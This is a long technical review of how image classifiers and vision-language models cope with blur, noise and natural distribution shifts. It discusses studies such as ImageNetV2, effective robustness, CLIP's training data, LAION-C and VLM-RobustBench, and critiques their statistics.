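Wolff and colleagues left the networks unchanged and blurred the pictures just before classification. They started from earlier results with Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier. Its mistakes resembled people's more than any earlier model's had, and those researchers suspected this was because it had learned to generate pictures. But Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blur does.

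Wolff and colleagues shrank images in the same way, or applied a Gaussian blur, before giving them to a large, non-generative CLIP model. The images came from the 17 image sets used in the 2021 comparison of people and models.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
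| CLIP, blur with σ = 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Blur lowered the model's accuracy by six percentage points but made its errors more like people's. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a person gets 28 of 100 pictures wrong, and a model gets 22 wrong, 11 of them the same ones. Their error consistency is 0.26. If blur causes the model to make six more errors, four of them on pictures the person also got wrong, error consistency rises to 0.36. If the new errors fell at random, only about one would be shared, and error consistency would drop to 0.21. So for error consistency to rise, enough of the new errors have to be on pictures that people also get wrong, presumably ones the model had been getting right from fine detail that people didn't pick up.

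People may have missed that detail because they saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. How faint a pattern of stripes people can detect depends on its frequency, and at such short exposures they are relatively insensitive to fine stripes. Wolff and colleagues calculated this sensitivity from earlier measurements and found that it was best imitated by a blur of about 2.5 pixels, the same blur that gave the highest error consistency. When they used the human sensitivity curve as the filter, error consistency was 0.365, about the same as with the best blur.

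Blurring the input made the errors of this model, and of almost all the others tested, more human-like. The reason is less certain, because the agreement between the best blur and human sensitivity is a correlation, and the researchers chose the best blur using the same pictures they report results on. They also didn't test people at longer exposures, where the best filter should be different. Shrinking the pictures was enough to give CLIP a higher score than Imagen's, so a model doesn't need to generate pictures to make human-like errors. But the researchers didn't run Imagen on full-size pictures, so it's unclear how much of its score comes from the shrinking.

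High accuracy also conflicts with making human-like errors. A model that never errs has an error consistency of zero with people who do. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on these pictures is 0.674, for a model with an accuracy of 67%. Blurring the input is therefore useful for modelling human vision but a poor way to make a classifier more reliable.

Vision-language models may not share people's sensitivity to different image frequencies. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed eight open models faint noise patterns of different frequencies and asked whether they could see a pattern. Some models' sensitivity curves had roughly the human shape and others came closer to the human level, but none matched both. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies.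 A model's curve helped predict how well it classified pictures with some frequencies removed. The answers also changed with the wording of the question, so part of the difference from people may come from how the models handle language rather than how they process images.

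## Does robustness to artificial blur and noise carry over to real photographs?

Most of the blurred and noisy pictures in the experiments so far were clean photographs altered by a program. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues found in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that networks also lose accuracy on new, unaltered photographs. Researchers have disagreed about whether training against artificial corruptions also reduces this loss.

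### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, called ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar upload period. Crowd workers then selected those that showed a given class, using instructions based on the originals. The new set has 10,000 photographs. If it matched the old set, each network's score should have stayed within about one percentage point of its original score.

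Instead, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points. One suspicion was that years of tuning had fitted networks to the particular pictures in the old test. In that case the newest networks, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. They actually lost slightly less, and the ranking of networks hardly changed. In percentages, the scores followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

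The researchers' leading explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. They had recorded what share of workers picked each picture and built three versions of the test set from the same pool.

| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers who picked each picture | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the shares in the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
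| The ten highest shares in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs of the same classes, yet accuracy varies by 14 points. The size of the drop on the matched version is uncertain. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites a reanalysis that found statistical biases in how the set was built and put the corrected drop at only 3.6 points.

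Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of how harder pictures could produce such a regular drop. Each picture has a difficulty, each network has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference. If difficulties follow a bell curve with the same spread in both test sets, every network moves down by the same amount k on the bell-curve scale:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − k

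Setting k to 0.35 comes close for networks of very different quality.

| Network | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Prediction with k = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.6% |

The model is only an illustration and does not specify what makes a picture difficult. Researchers know exactly what they changed when they add Gaussian noise or artificial snow. Recht and colleagues, however, could only suggest possible causes of difficulty, such as the size of the object, an unusual pose or a sepia filter. No single corruption describes the difference, so there is no obvious alteration to add to the training pictures.

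### Effective robustness

A network may do well on ImageNetV2 because it is more accurate in general, not because it is more robust. To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a shift natural if the pictures are unaltered and synthetic if someone altered them for the test.

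Their baseline comes from 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training. They converted each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)) and fitted a straight line from standard accuracy to shifted accuracy. Converted back to percentages, the line gives a function β, the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given standard accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

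Noisy Student, for example, scores 88.3% on the standard test. The line predicts a score of 79.7% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 8.6 points. Its actual score is 80.8%, a drop of 7.5 points, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points. It would need an effective robustness of 8.6 points to score as well on ImageNetV2 as on the standard test.

A bad model can score well on this measure. Suppose a network with 76% accuracy on the old test and 64% on the new one starts answering half the pictures at random. With 1,000 classes, random answers are almost never right, so its scores fall to about 38% and 32%. Recht and colleagues' line predicts only 22% on the new test for a network with 38% on the old one, so this useless change earns an effective robustness of 10 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test that a remedy produces in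 the same model, and a useful remedy has to improve both measures.

ImageNetV2 is still in use, but the meaning of the terms has changed. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines effective robustness as shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy. Random answers don't inflate this ratio, which stays at 0.84 in the example. But it favours accurate models. AlexNet scores 0.78 and PNASNet 0.87, though both lie very close to the line and therefore have almost no effective robustness in the original sense.

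### How well corruption tests predicted natural shifts

Among models that were not trained in the ordinary way, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For example, combining AugMix with DeepAugment cut a ResNet-50's error on corrupted pictures by about 17 points but raised its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 only from −0.8 to −0.1 points. The correlation between robustness to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

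The average over all corruptions hides differences between them. The table gives the correlations for blur and noise that the researchers added in memory, without saving the images as compressed files. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds. In the last column, a model counts as correct only if it is right on a video frame and on up to 20 similar frames around it.

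| Robustness to | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Groups of video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Defocus blur | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.01 | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

Robustness to artificial blur and noise predicts almost nothing about robustness to unusual positions, but it somewhat predicts robustness on video. Video frames are often a little soft, which may explain the link with blur, although very blurry frames were removed from this dataset. Neighbouring frames differ by small changes, much as a picture differs from its noisy or adversarially attacked copy.

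Even the higher correlations don't show that training on a corruption would help. One network trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point when the test changed the saturation, while an ordinary network lost 12. On groups of video frames, the two lost 18 and 19 points respectively. Training on motion blur gave a ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, but lowered its standard accuracy from 76.1% to 67.5%. By Recht and colleagues' line, the result is a net loss of roughly eight points on the new photographs.

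More training data was the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had −0.2. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change, so the number of pictures can't be what matters, at least within that range. They suspected that variety or label quality was more important.

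### Photographs that are really blurry

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the conclusion that robustness to corruptions doesn't carry over. None of the natural shifts in the earlier comparison consisted of blurry photographs, so they searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes.

An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 58.7% of the real blurry photographs and an average of 65% of images with ImageNet-C's four artificial blurs. Training with AugMix and DeepAugment together cut the error to 51.7% on real blur and 45% on artificial blur. The same training slightly raised the error on clean photographs, so these gains can't be a side effect of higher accuracy in general. Networks that did better on artificial blur also ranked higher on real blur, with few exceptions.

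The gains were smaller on real photographs. One remedy improved results by 20 points on artificial blur but only 7 on real blur, and the others kept between about two fifths and three quarters of their gains. Part of the reason may be that photographs labelled "blurry" on Flickr are unusual in other ways, such as being dark or badly framed. A better score on artificial blur is therefore good evidence of some improvement on real blur, but it doesn't reliably predict how large that improvement will be.

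### How both findings can be right

The same paper tested these remedies on shifts unrelated to blur. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The researchers also trained networks to recognise types of business from 200,000 pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them on shopfronts in France. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50. DeepAugment makes its training pictures by passing photographs through an image-processing network whose internal calculations the researchers have deliberately altered.

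| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Speckle noise | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial blur | 65% | 62% | 54% | 55% |
| Really blurry photographs | 58.7% | 56.9% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 63.9% | 62.1% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Shopfronts in North America | 27.2% | 28.5% | 26.6% | 30.5% |
| Shopfronts in France | 56.7% | 57.4% | 55.4% | 59.1% |

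On photographs taken in France, the error roughly doubled regardless of how the network was trained. A test on photographs of clothes gave a similar result. Changes in the garment's size, the viewpoint or how much of the garment was hidden lowered every network's score, and no remedy helped more than its better score on ordinary pictures would explain.

Artistic style falls in between. The more varied augmentations lowered the error on renditions by 5 or 6 points, while speckle noise lowered it by less than 2. Taori and colleagues found a similar benefit when they added ImageNet-R to their comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied augmentation makes a network less dependent on texture, the main difference between a photograph of a dog and an embroidered dog.

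So the two papers report compatible results and mostly disagree about how to generalise from them. A remedy for blur can only correct mistakes that blur causes. If 2% of the images in a test are blurred and the remedy cuts the error rate on those from 60% to 30%, overall accuracy rises by 0.6 percentage points, which is hard to notice on a set like ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues went too far when they called ImageNet-C a proxy for "real-world robustness", since their own shopfront photographs are also real-world images. Taori and colleagues were right about the average over corruptions, and they explicitly left open the possibility that a particular corruption predicts a particular natural shift.

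### CLIP and the role of training data

The gains of 2020 were small compared with those of CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* introduced in 2021. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the best match. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labels, an approach called zero-shot classification. CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, they lost about 6 points, while most ImageNet models lost 12.

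CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and many people attributed its robustness to language supervision. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

The first experiment added language without changing the pictures. The original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags were recovered for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. One network was trained on the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both had roughly the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's. Starting from the text-processing half of the trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

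The researchers then trained a network on the kind of pictures CLIP uses, but with nearly all the language removed. The pictures were about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, a set on which CLIP training does produce robust models. The network first learned from the pictures alone, then trained on class labels. The researchers labelled a picture only if its caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, which was true of just 11% of them.

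| Training on the 15 million pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, so the captions weren't necessary for it. Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred variations in the texts CLIP compares with each picture. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random answers do. CLIP's training objective, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart, didn't help when researchers applied it to ImageNet pictures. That left the choice of training pictures as the main cause. Language helps indirectly, because captions let researchers collect varied pictures without paying people to label them.

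*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) agrees. CLIP models trained on any of several web collections were robust, and those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures weren't.

Part of CLIP's advantage may come from the baseline it is compared against. That baseline describes models trained on ImageNet, which can exploit quirks of ImageNet's pictures that help only on the standard test. A model never trained on ImageNet has no such advantage to lose. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* makes the same point in CLIP's favour, and *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses how to compare such models. Further training on ImageNet does make CLIP less robust, as this explanation predicts. But *Interpreting CLIP* finds that a significant advantage remains, so the choice of baseline can't account for all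 of it.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP beat standard models on natural shifts but generally not on the benchmark's other tests. Robustness to natural shifts therefore doesn't guarantee robustness in general, and neither does a good score on ImageNet-C.

### Real cameras and real weather

Studies from 2025 support the use of artificial corruptions for some purposes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) looks at networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. Their performance on artificially corrupted scenes correlated very strongly with their performance on real scenes in conditions such as darkness, snow and fog. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same analysis and concludes that there is no need to photograph bad conditions.

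That conclusion is too strong. The analysis correlates raw performance, without subtracting what each network's accuracy on clear streets would predict. Better networks tend to do better on both kinds of test, which is the problem that effective robustness was meant to solve. The result is good evidence that artificial corruptions can help in choosing between networks for bad weather, but weaker evidence that a remedy developed using them will work outdoors.

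Real cameras also produce combinations of effects that the usual corruptions don't imitate. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes ImageNet-ES, for which researchers rephotographed 2,000 pictures with a physical camera to produce 202,000 images. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), they displayed the pictures on a monitor and tried 27 combinations of aperture, shutter speed and ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies the signal, which also amplifies grain). A slow shutter with a high ISO can wash out a picture, while a fast shutter with a low ISO can leave it nearly black. Existing augmentations didn't cover these changes. Adding the real captures to training improved robustness even on conventional benchmarks, and choosing better camera settings improved accuracy significantly without changing the network.

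More and better training data hasn't removed the difference between controlled tests and real ones. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares controlled data sets, in which researchers control each shift, with real-world sets, in which several shifts may occur together unnoticed. Pre-training raised a ResNet-50's score by 22.5 points on the controlled sets and by 15.2 on the real ones. The best model can also depend on the subject. Koddenbrock and colleagues tested models in six fields, ranging from medical scans to satellite pictures. CLIP was the most robust on average, but SigLIP did better by relative measures in some specialised fields.

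Artificial blur is a fair substitute for real blur for comparing networks, although it tends to exaggerate the improvement. There is less evidence for noise, because none of these studies collected grainy photographs as Hendrycks and colleagues did blurry ones. Neither artificial blur nor artificial noise can substitute for a change in what the pictures show. For example, training on a blurred photograph of an American pharmacy may help a network recognise that pharmacy through a dirty lens, but it does not show the network what pharmacies look like in France.

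## Models trained on web-scale data: LAION-C and tests of vision-language models

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's advantage on natural shifts to its training images, and the same explanation could apply to blur and noise. ImageNet contains few blurred photographs, so blurred images test how a network trained only on ImageNet handles something new. A training set of hundreds of millions of web images probably includes many that are blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests models trained on such data on anything unfamiliar.

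### Blur and noise in the training data

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. They also found that current models' average accuracy on ImageNet-C stays close to 60% or above, even at high severities. In their view, CLIP may score well on older tests because its training images are more like the test images, rather than because it handles unexpected images better.

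They go further and write that added noise and blur no longer count as a distribution shift, which is too strong. A test made up entirely of badly blurred photographs still differs from a training collection in which only some are blurred, so it is a shift, even if its pictures are no longer out of distribution. Someone with a dirty lens just needs a model that works on blurred pictures, whether because it generalises or because it trained on similar ones. The reason matters for predicting how the model will handle a defect absent from its training data.

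### Six invented distortions

To test that, Li and colleagues designed distortions that they thought would be rare even on the web.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each small tile with another picture of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels apart |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes |
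| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars |
| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid |

Each distortion has five intensities. The researchers set the strongest so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer did no better than chance. Even the mildest sticker setting hides about two thirds of the object, and the strongest hides 92%.

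The test contains about 131,000 distorted images, made from 273 ImageNet validation photographs in each of 16 everyday categories. Li and colleagues ran 58 classifiers on it. They also tested two general-purpose vision-language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 48,000 of the images.

### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen people each classified 600 images and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the experiments of 2018 and 2021. Short exposure may have lowered people's accuracy in those experiments, but it can't explain the results here.

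The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. The "best classifier" is the best of 16 for which the researchers list full results.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best classifier | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
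| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people, who were far ahead in 2018. That holds for most of the table, although the best person was about four points ahead on mosaics, and people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. Averaged over all six distortions, the best model, a large vision transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%. The highest human scores on each distortion average 55.2%, even though they could come from different people. Older networks are still far behind, with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaging 19.9%.

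Comparing the best person with the best classifier slightly favours the models. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the best person on each distortion is the best of about six, while the best classifier is the best of 16.

The models' largest leads are on pictures where something covers the object or changes its brightness. Li and colleagues suspect that the models rely partly on the background, because the strongest stickers hide almost all of the object. The classifiers in the table had an advantage here because they had all trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and could have learned which backgrounds go with which objects. When GPT-4o and Gemini made mistakes on pictures with stickers, they typically named something shown on a sticker instead of the object underneath.

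Another possible reason is that some of these models had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. This training is evidently not enough by itself, since a large BEiT v2 trained this way got 43.8% right with stickers but only 11.8% with geometric shapes, where guessing would get 6.25%.

The models were highly accurate, but their errors were not human-like. The error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text, or from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption. Li and colleagues read this as evidence that the models, like older ones, use different strategies from people. The result is hard to judge without knowing how well two people agree on the same images, which the experiment couldn't measure because only one person saw each image. On the 2021 image sets, the average consistency between two people was 0.43. If people agree about as much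 on LAION-C, the most human-like models agree with people about as much as people agree with each other, and the least human-like models agree with them far less.

### Training on the distortions

Low scores on LAION-C could simply mean that the distortions destroy the information needed for an answer. To check, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pre-trained on LAION pictures and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4% and on mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6%. On each of the other four distortions it reached about 90% or more. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. (A breakdown by intensity gives averages of about 45% and 61% for stickers, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain.)

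Most of the pictures therefore still contain enough information to identify the category, though that information may not be about the object. The trained model scored far above the best person on stickers, and Li and colleagues think it probably relied on cues that people would not use. They present the experiment only as a measure of how much usable information is left, not as a way to make models more robust.

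### Is LAION-C really less familiar than ImageNet-C?

LAION-C tests generalisation only if its distortions are rare in web data. Part of the evidence for this is a distance between collections of pictures. Li and colleagues ran the collections through a CLIP model and compared the values it computed, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID):

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average values for the two collections, C₁ and C₂ are tables of how the values vary together, and tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. The result is zero if the averages and the tables match. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

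This shows that LAION-C looks less like the average web picture, but averages may be the wrong comparison, because Mintun and colleagues found that a few training examples similar to a corruption are enough to protect a network against it. If one in 10,000 of LAION-400M's pictures were a photo mosaic, a model would train on 40,000 mosaics, and the FID would hardly change. Photo mosaics and "glitch art" are established genres online. Li and colleagues searched for blur and noise but describe no similar search for these genres. The FID also tends to grow with the strength of a distortion, so some of the difference between 70 and 40 may be due only to LAION-C altering its pictures more.

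Their other numerical evidence is how hard the test is for models. They reason that if the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second is probably less familiar. But they had picked distortions that models found hard, after simpler ones proved too easy, and had then tuned the strongest settings until models scored at chance, so low scores were part of the design. Pictures can also be hard for other reasons, such as a sticker covering the object. The argument is circular too, because the same low score can't show both that the pictures are unfamiliar and that the model handles unfamiliar pictures badly.

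Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by making their new corruptions about as hard as those in ImageNet-C. If the same control were used here and web-trained models did worse on the invented distortions than on blur and noise, familiarity would be a likely reason. A more direct test would be to train one model on web pictures and another on the same pictures with the blurred and grainy ones removed.

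It is still plausible that blur is much more common online than bent vertical strokes, but it is less clear how much this matters. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that about 83% of all pairs of models came in the same order on both. If web-trained models had only memorised the older corruptions, their scores on those should predict their scores on the new ones less well. Some of the agreement may come from general accuracy, which neither score corrects for.

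### VLM-RobustBench

In LAION-C, every model chooses one of 16 labels. People mostly use vision-language models to answer questions about a picture, and a model can sometimes guess the answer from the question. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. They applied 42 changes to the images at three strengths each, and seven others, such as flips, that have only one setting, for a total of 133 settings.

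The study used 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which are mostly about what a picture shows, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which are university-level and have ten possible answers. The main results come from nine models that answered without first writing out their reasoning.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on MMBench, averaged within each family. Zoom blur, shot noise and JPEG compression are at their strongest setting.

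| Change to the picture | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur, mildest | 7.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 6.8 |
| Glass blur, strongest | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| JPEG compression | 0.3 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Elastic distortion, strongest | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.4 | 24.7 |
| Enlargement, strongest | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |

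So blur and noise still reduce accuracy, even if they are common in web data. Gemma and InternVL lost more than twice as much accuracy to shot noise as Qwen and Molmo did. Within a family, more parameters made little difference. The Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters each lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy in 3.8% of the settings, and the one with 8 billion did in 5.3%.

Saxena and colleagues emphasise that the severity of a corruption is a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. Averaged over the nine models, the mildest glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points, while cutting the brightness to a tenth lowered them by only 1.6. The 1.6 figure may be too low, because a separate table gives a drop of 4.0 points for the Qwen models under strong darkening. In all four model families, glass blur lowered scores less at its strongest setting than at its mildest.

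This apparent paradox can arise because severity is only a label that the researchers attach to a setting. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the result, and the settings listed for the three strengths differ only in the width of the smoothing. If the swapping stays the same, a wider blur partly hides the scrambled pixels, so the "mildest" setting leaves them sharpest.

The largest losses, up to 33.9 points, came from enlarging the picture by a factor of six. Saxena and colleagues attribute them to traces that the enlargement leaves between pixels, and suggest that such traces, like elastic distortion, disrupt models that process a picture in small patches. But enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, so such a large loss may depend on how the software crops or shrinks the result before passing it to the model. The results for elastic distortion are better evidence that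 these models are sensitive to changes in local geometry. The results for flips are harder to interpret. Mirroring a picture lowered the score by 6.9 points, but it can also change the right answer to a question about left and right.

### What the picture is worth to a model

A loss of ten points means more to a model that gains 12 points from seeing the picture than to one that gains 50. Saxena and colleagues therefore also asked every question without its picture and computed a relative corruption error:

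relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture)

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and 42.0% without pictures, so the pictures added 48.2 points. The strongest enlargement lowered its score the most, by 30.2 points, which is 63% of that gain (the relative error). On MMMU-Pro, the same model's largest loss was only 9.0 points, but the pictures added just 11.4 points, so the relative error was 79%.

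Relative error becomes unstable when pictures add little to a model's accuracy. The MMMU-Pro pictures raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by only 7.1 points. Two settings lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points, which gives a relative error above 100% and would imply that a damaged picture is worse than none. Its average relative error over all settings was −6.8%, which would imply that damage helped, but the corresponding accuracy gain was only about half a percentage point, too small to be meaningful.

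Reasoning can increase both a model's accuracy on clean pictures and the amount of accuracy it loses on degraded ones. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that writes out its reasoning before answering scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro pictures, compared with 35.2% for the direct version. But its largest drop was 23.1 points, compared with 9.0 for the direct version. The reasoning version may make more use of the pictures, and so lose more accuracy when they are degraded. On MMBench, where the direct version already did well, the largest drops were almost the same.

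### Why drops of one or two points mean little

One percentage point on 869 questions is about nine questions. Some answers change from right to wrong under a corruption and others from wrong to right, and both add to the uncertainty. If a is the share that turn wrong, b the share that turn right and n the number of questions, the drop is a − b and its standard error is:

standard error = √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

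At the mildest settings, a averaged 1.8% and b 1.1% on MMBench, a drop of 0.7 points. The standard error for one model is about 0.6 points, so the 95% range is from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 1.9. At the middle settings, the average drop is 1.9 points, with a range from a loss of 0.4 to a loss of 3.3. A one-point drop may therefore be due to chance, and two models that differ by two points may be equally robust. If none of the 133 settings per model had any effect, six or seven would still pass the usual significance test by chance.

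Saxena and colleagues report that accuracy didn't fall steadily as the change got stronger for 30% of model-change combinations on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They take this as the models' true behaviour because each picture is always changed in exactly the same way. That removes randomness from the changes, but the results still depend on which questions were sampled. If a change has no effect, the accuracy drops at its three severity levels come in random order, and five of the six possible orders count as violations of a steady fall. Many of the violations may therefore come from harmless changes. The results for glass blur, enlargement and elastic distortion, however, are too large and too similar across models to be luck.

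### Other measurements of noise and blur

Moderate noise also did little harm to a much larger system. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected GLM-5.3, a text-only large language model, to an existing image encoder and trained only a small network between the two. Pictures raised the model's accuracy on MMMU-Pro from 41.85% to 62.89%. Noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.10, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, caused no clear loss of accuracy. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 lowered accuracy by 21.4 points, about as much as the pictures had raised it.

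Noise of 0.10, also the strongest Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench, is about 26 brightness levels. Dodge and Karam tested up to 100 in 2016. Noise of 1.0 left the digits of 2013 hardly readable. The results for GLM-5.3 therefore don't show where between 0.10 and 1.0 accuracy starts to fall. To avoid exaggerating the loss, Lee and colleagues chose the severe settings on 180 questions and measured the damage on the other 1,550. When researchers report the worst of 133 settings on the same questions they used to find it, chance slightly inflates the measured loss.

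A model can also be bad even if its performance drops only slightly on corrupted images. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested several older open models on images with noise, blur and snow. They trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the output of each model's image encoder, then compared the classifier's accuracy with that of the model's text answers.

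| Model | Encoder, clean | Encoder, corrupted | Text answers, clean | Text answers, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% | 95.2% | 38.0% | 38.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0% | 95.3% | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3% | 89.7% | 94.1% | 87.3% |

Most of BLIP-2's text answers were already wrong on clean images, and corruption seemed not to lower their accuracy further. Its encoder identified almost every object in clean images but lost accuracy on corrupted ones. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the text answers only appear to be the most robust stage, because so little of what the encoder captures reaches them. LLaVA-NEXT answers well on clean images, and under corruption its text answers lose almost as much accuracy as its encoder does.

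The choice of pictures can mislead in a similar way. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* tested a compressed version of Qwen-7B, which stores each parameter in four bits, on 100 pictures chosen from those it had already answered correctly. Its score on the clean pictures therefore had to be 100%. Under a 2-pixel blur it fell to 97%, while the uncompressed version scored 97% with and without the blur. The paper takes the compressed version's drop as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive to blur, but the two versions did equally well on the blurred pictures.

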